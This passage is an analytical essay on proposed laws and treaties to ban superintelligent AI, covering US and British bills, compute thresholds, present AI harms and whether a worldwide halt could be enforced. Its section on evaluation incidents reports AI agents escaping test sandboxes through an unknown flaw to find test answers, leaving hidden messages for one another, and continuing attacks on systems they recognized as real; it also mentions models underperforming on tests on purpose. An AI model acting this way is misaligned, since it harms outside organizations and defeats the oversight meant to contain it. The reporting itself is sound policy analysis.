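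Marcus wrote this on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, before its full text was out. "Unilateral" is only partly right, because the bill would also direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. But US companies would have to obey at once, and the agreements might never come. The ban would not be strictly "permanent" either, since Congress could repeal it, but a company could not end it by showing that its system was safe. Companies would therefore have less reason to pay for research that might show this.

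People who believe superintelligence is feasible don't necessarily support a ban either. Miotti notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman also describes OpenAI as primarily a superintelligence research company. One way to hold both views is to believe that someone will build it anyway and that a careful company should get there first. So the choice of policy depends at least as much on whether a failure would be permanent and whether a ban would stop rivals as on any forecast.

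### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. The sponsors describe its central definition inconsistently. Their summary uses the phrase "match or exceed", while the press release refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". A system as good as a competent professional at most desk work would be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the press release's.

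The bill also bans what it calls precursors. As Reason explains, a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company that made it. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

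According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, individual violators would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Reason adds that people could be convicted for recklessness as well as for deliberate violations.

ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. The department's rules would end the bill's pause. The department would also monitor leading systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

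Reason objects that the bill's precursor rule would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors gave evidence for this when they announced the bill, saying that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue about whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualification.

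The objection is convincing as a reading of the text, but it may not trouble the sponsors. Casar said in the press release that models are already too powerful for anyone to control properly, and that Congress should immediately ban "AI systems too powerful to control". If the bill reflects that view, it covers present systems on purpose, and companies could keep a model by removing the forbidden abilities under the department's supervision. LeCun's objection would then fail, because the bill would ban something that exists. But supporters could no longer reassure voters that a ban on superintelligence would not affect ordinary AI.

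The plan to remove dangerous abilities is technically difficult because they can overlap with useful ones. A model that can find a security flaw to repair it can usually find one to exploit it, so removing the second ability would probably damage the first. A ban on possession could also affect researchers who keep a dangerous model to study it, so the exemptions matter as much as the definition.

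Reason also complains that the bill judges systems by what they could do instead of by harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because laws on explosives and dangerous pathogens do the same, and for good reason, since the harm can't be reversed. But those laws can list the substances they cover, while the phrase "could lead to" doesn't specify any technology and could apply even to reading comprehension, which could lead to superintelligence.

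### The British bill

British legislators have a different text, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it and that Miotti's group ControlAI drafted it. Bills of this kind rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support this one but is considering narrower measures against national security risks.

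ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition has the advantage of specifying the danger instead of comparing AI with human intelligence. A machine that excelled at mathematics but could not threaten the state would remain legal.

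But testers cannot safely find out whether a system could defeat an army. The definition may also cover systems that are far from general. Miotti's essay cites the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A British model that did the same to British intelligence agencies would arguably be "superintelligent" under the draft, even if it were mediocre at everything except hacking. Sobel's earlier amendment on emergency shutdown powers used a different definition, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It required a system to escape human oversight and upend international stability as well as compromise national security, so the same hacking model might not have qualified.

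To avoid having to wait for the finished system, the draft regulates three kinds of precursor:

- Resources, beginning with computation. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it and report to the government.
- Skills, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
- "Accelerants", meaning research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely. The first is automated AI research, which would be a crime.

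Developing superintelligence or pursuing automated AI research could bring a life sentence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order forfeiture of the model, its training data and the hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction.

The draft also makes recklessness a crime. It presumes that a substantial risk existed if a developer's work led to a "material improvement" in one of the listed skills. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person would have acted differently. But almost every new leading model is better at hacking than the one before, so the presumption would apply to most large developers.

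The draft would also hinder some safety research. When a court considers a developer's extra precautions, it must ignore any meant to manage the risks of superintelligence rather than prevent its development, which excludes most alignment work. The ban on automated research might also cover the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, because the AI agents chose their own training methods and nobody approved each step in advance. If the researchers had run it in London under this law, they might have faced prosecution, and their good intentions would have been no defense. People who believe, as Miotti does, that no technical solution is in sight may accept the loss of such research, but people who hope to use AI to speed up safety research should not.

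### Three ways to define what is banned

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids most of these difficulties because it isn't a law. Its signatories include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and one of them would probably not have signed a longer text. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A company could therefore run a million copies of a system that equaled its best researchers without breaking the prohibition. The statement also leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, and whether even a majority as large as the 76 percent in the AAAI survey would count.

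Legislators who want to turn such a statement into law can define the banned technology by what it can do, by the computation used to build it, or by what its developers are trying to achieve.

People care about what a system can do, but a developer learns this only after training it, when any illegal development has already happened. Measured capability also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's memory software, so a legal limit of 80 percent would have allowed the first setup and banned the second. The US bill tries to deal with this by including systems that someone can "easily" modify, which leaves a court to decide what is easy. Marcus also criticizes the bill as naive about benchmarking. A company or government that wants to keep building can choose favorable tests or have a model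 do badly on purpose.

Computation is much easier to count, and a developer knows the figure before training starts. S. 2938, a US Senate bill from 2025 that would set up a testing program without banning anything, uses it in this way. Congress Docket reports that the bill defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it defines superintelligence separately, by capability. The weakness of a fixed number is that methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, then after four years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with

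$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^4} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is about 1 percent of the limit. A regulator could lower the limit every year, but would then cover more and more ordinary projects. Counting only training also misses the computation that a model uses when it reasons at run time. And if Byrnes is right that a brain-like method could run on a single gaming chip, no practical limit would stop it.

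Defining a banned technology by its purpose has worked before. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and left other military lasers alone. But an engineer has to design a blinding laser deliberately, while a model can become good at hacking because its developers wanted it to be good at programming. Companies can also change their stated purpose. OpenAI calls itself a superintelligence company today, but under a ban on pursuing superintelligence it could describe the same training run as work on a better office assistant.

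| Defined by | Example | What it could miss | What it could catch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with people | US bill | A system that does badly on the test, by design or for lack of the right software | Broadly skilled systems already in use |
| Power over the state | British bill | A system whose full abilities nobody dares to test | A narrow hacking tool |
| Training computation | S. 2938, for testing only | Efficient new methods and heavy use of run-time reasoning | Large models with harmless uses, such as weather forecasting |
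| Developers' purpose | British bill's crime of automated AI research | Abilities that nobody planned | Automated safety research |

Combining these criteria helps because each has a different use. A regulator can use the amount of computation to choose which projects to examine before training, and capability tests to decide what happens to the finished model. Purpose is most useful in court, for distinguishing a deliberate violation from an accident. But no combination lets legislators ban only the future system. To prevent it, they have to restrict something that exists earlier, so they have to decide how much of present AI they are willing to give up.

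Casar now seems willing to start with less. Reason reports that in November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and thought that some Republicans might support it. Recursive self-improvement is a more definite target than anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, but the larger bill uses the term once and never defines it. A definition would have to say how much of the work a machine may do. Anthropic estimated that share at 26 percent for August, so the company would already have exceeded a limit of a quarter but might not reach a limit of a half for months. ControlAI's draft instead treats AI research as automated only if the system influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. The draft doesn't say how carefully the person must look, so a company could comply by having someone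 approve them without checking.

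## Which dangers arise before strong general AI

AI systems well short of strong general AI have already been involved in serious harm. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' computers during tests, and US forces used AI to help choose targets in a war. Someone who expects strong general AI only after mid-century still has to decide what to do about such systems.

### Agents that left their test environments

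OpenAI and Anthropic test how well their models can hack, so that they know which safeguards a model needs before release. During these tests they remove some of the usual safeguards to see everything the model can do, and rely on cutting it off from the internet to prevent harm.

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, got around that barrier. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software on its network, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, traces the behavior partly to training that had rewarded some earlier cheating. The agents also rarely gave up, even on problems that may have had no solution, and they left messages for one another in a system not designed for that purpose. A team at OpenAI noticed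 some of this behavior in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not realize how much it mattered.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations in total, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A setup mistake had left Claude's machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not, so it did not have to escape. The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. The oldest continued its attack, another suspected that it was on the real internet but then persuaded itself that it was not, and the newest stopped.

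Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes the faulty connection, but not the oldest model, which recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued each time. The newest model's restraint is encouraging, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The European Commission asked both companies for details in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is still studying the replies and could open formal investigations in December or January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes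 from a test. If it does not, EU regulators have the least power over a model when it has the fewest safeguards. The research exemption makes sense for experiments that can harm only the laboratory, but these harmed other people.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission identified the attack as a US airstrike and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) relayed a report that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had also found the United States at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by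 late October.

Nobody disputes that US forces used AI in the war with Iran. Their main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, reduces hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, about 340 a day.

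Accounts differ on what AI contributed to this mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. Sources also told Semafor that people were to blame. In October, people involved in the military's internal review gave Bloomberg a different account, which EconoTimes summarizes. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise.

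These accounts are compatible. A person can make the final decision and still depend on a recommendation that software produced from a wrong record. The original error would then be human, and the software would have passed it on to people who had little time to catch it. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened until the Pentagon publishes its evidence.

Faster targeting can also kill more civilians even if each decision improves. If the military strikes N targets a day and a fraction e of them are mistakes, it makes N × e mistakes a day. Suppose AI halves e but triples N. The number of mistakes then rises by half:

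$$3N \times \frac{e}{2} = 1.5\,Ne$$

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied an earlier case, the US military's first experiments with AI in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose when the military introduced the technology, although the timing alone doesn't prove AI was the cause. AI might also prevent some mistakes. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check of each target against public maps, and such a check could have flagged the school. It would help only if someone had the time and authority to act on the warning.

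### Persuasion

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to persuade strangers in text conversations. Some of the people were elite debaters, including world champions, who had three weeks' notice and could win cash prizes. AI still moved opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. In another of the study's experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

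AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more claims of fact persuaded people more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Support for a specific payment shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion,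 too little to distinguish from no effect, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few chances, because 40 percent of its users never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to bring up economic topics. If it had no effect on those people, its average effect on the other 60 percent was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057\ \text{standard deviations}$$

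which is still only about a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. So a lack of opportunities explains just part of the difference. The rest is probably due to the chatbot's instructions, which allowed it only a passing mention.

Both studies found that AI is very persuasive once someone agrees to a long conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their conclusion is convincing in the case of a company that secretly wants to steer its users' politics, but less reassuring about fundraisers, campaigns or swindlers, who start conversations themselves. AI's effect on opinions also fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a swindler only needs it to last until the victim pays.

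### Help with hacking and biological weapons

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their agents to attack outsiders, but a criminal might want an agent to do so. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step hacking operations. OpenAI takes the Hugging Face incident as evidence that these abilities also work against real systems. It expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Anyone can download an open-source model and remove its safeguards.

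The evidence on biological weapons is less direct, because nobody can run the decisive experiment. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of the danger. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply. But today's models are much more capable than those of 2025, so neither assessment is a reason to be confident that they are safe.

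The table compares these dangers. "Ban" here means a law that forbids only superintelligence. A broader law such as the Sanders and Casar bill would also cover some hacking models, through its list of precursors.

| Danger | Does it need strong general AI? | Would a ban reach it? | Would safety research reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that leave their tests | No | No | Yes: better containment, monitoring and training |
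| Mistaken targets in war | No | No | A little: software could show how old a record is, but staffing and military rules matter more |
| Mass persuasion | No | No | Partly: tests can reveal hidden instructions, but a model that persuades people for its owner is working as intended |
| Criminal hacking | No | No | Partly: companies can make their own models refuse, but users can undo this in open models |
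| Help with biological weapons | No, if the model only has to assist a person | No | Partly: tests and refusals help, with the same gap for open models |

Many entries in the last column are further evidence against the claim that safety research has nothing to work on. The column also shows the limits of such research. For example, technical work on a model won't correct an outdated military database.

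### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put more effort into protecting the things that AI might damage. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the view that it is a separate species that may become superintelligent. They oppose policies that try to keep the technology out of most people's hands, because such policies are hard to enforce and fail badly when they fail. They prefer resilience, which means helping society withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, so an email filter is a better place to stop the fraud than the model that writes the email.

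Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, as some readers had thought. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously that it might automate AI research. But they think how quickly people and organizations change will determine how fast society changes, and they don't assume that superintelligence would remove this limit. They also report that in their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents.

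Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that works even when people who would misuse the models have access to them. They are surprised that some of the harshest critics of the AI industry share the industry's belief in an all-powerful superintelligence and therefore focus on slowing AI's progress.

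The hacking incidents support the case for resilience but also show how much resilience is missing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with help from its own AI agents, and it investigated using open models, which a strict policy of restriction might have made unavailable. Claude, by contrast, got into its targets without needing any complex flaws. Its methods included exploiting weak passwords, reading login details from an exposed page and publishing a malicious software package that one company's security scanner installed. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the attack.

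Resilience also suits some dangers much better than others. A company can restore its computers from backups, and a bank can refund a victim of fraud. But an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone produced a vaccine, so for that danger it makes sense to restrict the most harmful knowledge and materials as well. Adding such restrictions is consistent with the "broad portfolio of defenses" that Kapoor and colleagues favor, but resilience can't replace restriction everywhere.

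### Whether talk of AGI distracts from present harm

Some critics think the debate about AGI draws attention away from people harmed by existing systems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects even to the field's name, arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began as marketing for a research grant. She adds that people who speak of thinking machines benefit from their audience's familiarity with science fiction. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September and that such language misdirects public concern.

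Bender's point about the term "AI" is useful to legislators. A chatbot that argues about basic income, an agent that hacks companies, and Maven have little in common as policy problems, and a single law on AI would probably handle at least one of them badly. The claim about distraction is harder to support. Sinha names the Hugging Face incident, which was a present harm, as one of the two triggers for September's discussion, so in this case concern about future and current AI rose together. Minab is a better example for the critics, because a law against superintelligence would not protect the next school that a military database lists as a base.

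Not all of the critics oppose restrictions on AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres among researchers who contest the motives and values behind AGI. In the 2024 paper it cites, Gebru and Torres urged researchers to stop trying to build a system that does everything and to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can work out how to test those for safety. Like Miotti and Yudkowsky, they want people to stop trying to build AGI, but for different reasons.

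### Whether a halt would limit these harms

Supporters of a ban can reply that halting AI's progress would limit several present dangers too, and that resilience may come too late because attackers move faster than defenders. A simple model makes the second point precise. Suppose a company develops a model that finds new kinds of security flaws and immediately warns defenders. Attackers get an equally good model after d months, and defenders need r months to repair the flaws. If r is larger than d, attackers have an opening of

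$$r - d \text{ months}$$

If r is 12 months and d is 6, the opening lasts 6 months. If an equally disruptive model appears every 6 months, a new opening begins as soon as the last one closes, and defenders never catch up. If development halts, they catch up within a year. Resilience shortens r and restricting access lengthens d, so either can also close the opening.

This is a reasonable argument for slowing development while defenders are behind. But it assumes that new models help attackers more than defenders, and Hugging Face's defenders also used AI. It also doesn't support a ban on superintelligence alone, which would allow better and better hacking models until one reached that much higher level. For defenders to catch up, development would have to halt at about the present level of ability.

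Even that kind of halt would leave existing models in use. A limit on the computation used to train new models would not have changed the decision to strike Minab, because the military already had Maven. It would not make existing models less persuasive either. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and part of Velez and colleagues' chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2, an open model that people have already downloaded and no government can recall. Engineers could also keep improving the software around old models, as OpenAI did when it raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with better memory software.

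A ceiling would help most with dangers that grow with each new model, such as hacking and perhaps assistance with biological weapons, by keeping them from getting much worse. To address targeting and persuasion, governments would need rules on how people use existing models, and they could adopt these with or without a halt.

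## Whether a worldwide halt could be enforced

A ceiling on new models would help against dangers such as hacking only if it held in every country. A government that stops its own companies gains little if a rival's companies carry on, and it will soon let its own resume if it suspects the rival of cheating. Supporters of a halt therefore have to explain how inspectors would detect a forbidden project and what anyone could do about it.

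The most detailed answer comes from MIRI, which moved its main effort from theoretical research to policy in 2024. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty of 15 articles and explain the reasons for each. They admit that no government is ready to sign it.

### How MIRI's agreement would work

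Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries can join. The two governments form a council that acts only when both agree, and a technical body under it runs inspections and adjusts the limits. Members may not sell AI chips to countries that stay out, which gives those countries a reason to join.

The draft limits the computation that developers may use to train a model:

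| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Forbidden |

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low, since 50 to 100 models were already above it in mid-2025. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, a hundred times the ceiling, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People could go on using the models already above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a number low enough to leave a wide margin.

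Limits on training are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft would give members 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is easier because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them.

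Inspectors at the declared sites would check that the chips run finished models and do not train new ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow connections would make this easier to check.

If a country broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. A member leaving would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The halt would end only when alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, which might take decades.

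### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in real training it manages perhaps 40 percent of that. Over a year, 16 of them do

$$16 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

so they would need five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which is faster, and busier chips, and get two years. On either figure, a group with an undeclared cluster of this size would find it impractical to train a forbidden model with today's methods.

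But methods improve. The draft relies on an older estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, the 16 chips could do in one year what would now take

$$2 \times 10^{23} \times 3^5 \approx 5 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is fifty times the ceiling and about ten times what OpenAI used to train its open model gpt-oss-120B. With MIRI's assumption of faster chips, the result is 1.2 × 10²⁶, in the range of the largest training runs so far.

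Newer estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3, based on the falling price of AI after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025 and projects about 20 for the following year.

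The table shows how soon 16 chips running for a year could match two amounts of present-day training, if progress continued at each rate.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Matches 10²⁴ FLOP after | Matches 10²⁶ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of several ranges | 2.3 years | 9 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
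| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 20 times | MIRI's expectation for 2026 | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | Top of MIRI's measured range | 5 months | 1.5 years |

The two highest figures probably overstate the danger. They measure how quickly developers learn to match a level that someone else has already reached, and those developers can copy from the leader. A small group trying to surpass every existing model would have nobody to copy. The data are also poor, because companies keep their training computation secret and benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still concludes that the gain is probably severalfold per year.

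*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that progress might not continue at these rates once computation stopped growing. Most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In one comparison, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress depends on scale in this way, a cap on computation would slow it too, and the table is too pessimistic.

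That would make a halt easier to enforce, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the gain, and a cap on computation would do little to stop developers from improving their data. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation.

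### Why the plan includes a ban on research

Because of this arithmetic, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, although they call this "normally a bad idea". The draft would let the technical body prohibit work on more efficient general training methods, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across many scattered sites. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

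The ban is workable only as long as progress depends on a group of specialists small enough for officials to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials could interview all of them. Watching the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would already be a heavy burden, and millions or tens of millions of people know the basics.

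One discovery can also undo years of enforcement. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress, and an equally large step could come without warning. An entirely different method could weaken enforcement even more. Scher and colleagues expect that alternatives to deep learning would probably need far less computation, and they acknowledge that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". The technical body could extend the ban to brain-inspired AI, the kind Byrnes expects to succeed, but a few researchers working on it with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

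In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would also face a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. AI researchers would have a stronger claim than the magazine did, since most of their methods have harmless uses.

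AI that does research is a newer problem that has grown since MIRI wrote the draft. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, it was not clear that those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can do the research itself. Governments would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

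Stopping people from running an existing model is much harder than stopping them from training a new one. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape the inspections in MIRI's 2025 draft could run one. A halt that began in 2027 would therefore need stricter rules than that draft contains.

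Barnett also notes that some of the ways governments could lose the ability to impose a halt are harder to reverse than others. If chips were scattered, governments could still find them, with difficulty. But he considers it almost impossible to reverse the discovery of a better algorithm or the training of a dangerous model, since no country could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy. This is a good reason for governments to start tracking chips early, even if they haven't decided whether they want a halt.

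### Which of the four cases suit a halt

| Case | What limits on chips would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Known techniques suffice | Work best, because the dangerous step takes large data centers that inspectors can find |
| 2. Known techniques suffice once a component is added | Work if the finished system still needs a lot of computation |
| 3. A different method that needs little computation | Almost nothing, so everything depends on the ban on research |
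| 4. Out of reach for decades | Prevent little for a long time, while better methods wear the limits down |

Limits on chips are therefore most useful to people who think known techniques can produce strong general AI. Someone who thinks those techniques will fail, and concludes that the only serious choices are a total ban or nothing, may be choosing a ban that would be hard to enforce in the future they expect. This is a strong objection to the position of anyone who, like Byrnes, expects a method that needs little computing power.

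If known techniques are enough to produce strong general AI and the forecasts of autumn 2026 are right, governments have perhaps only a year or two to negotiate a halt, build an inspection service and find the chips.

### Secret projects

The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding a project. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find large data centers but would have little chance of finding small ones. The table shows their judgment alongside how long a hidden site would need to exceed the 10²⁴ limit, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

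| Hidden H100s | Chance that other countries would find them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 month |
| Under 100 | Low | More than 9 months |

A government might therefore be able to hide enough chips to break the limit within a month. But the limit is so low that breaking it is not yet dangerous. With today's methods, the same 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest runs. This wide margin is the draft's best feature, but algorithmic progress would eliminate it.

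The draft's inspection powers are limited because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first those two countries are its only members. Perhaps neither would sign a treaty without a veto. In practice, each would rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers from the other side, which is why the draft calls for both to run independent verification.

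The threat of force has a similar gap. Members could credibly threaten to bomb a data center in a small country, but hardly one in China or the United States. Scher and colleagues cite a cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the nuclear treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its program despite sanctions. Between China and the United States, the agreement would last only as long as both governments feared superintelligence more than falling behind.

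### If only some countries stop

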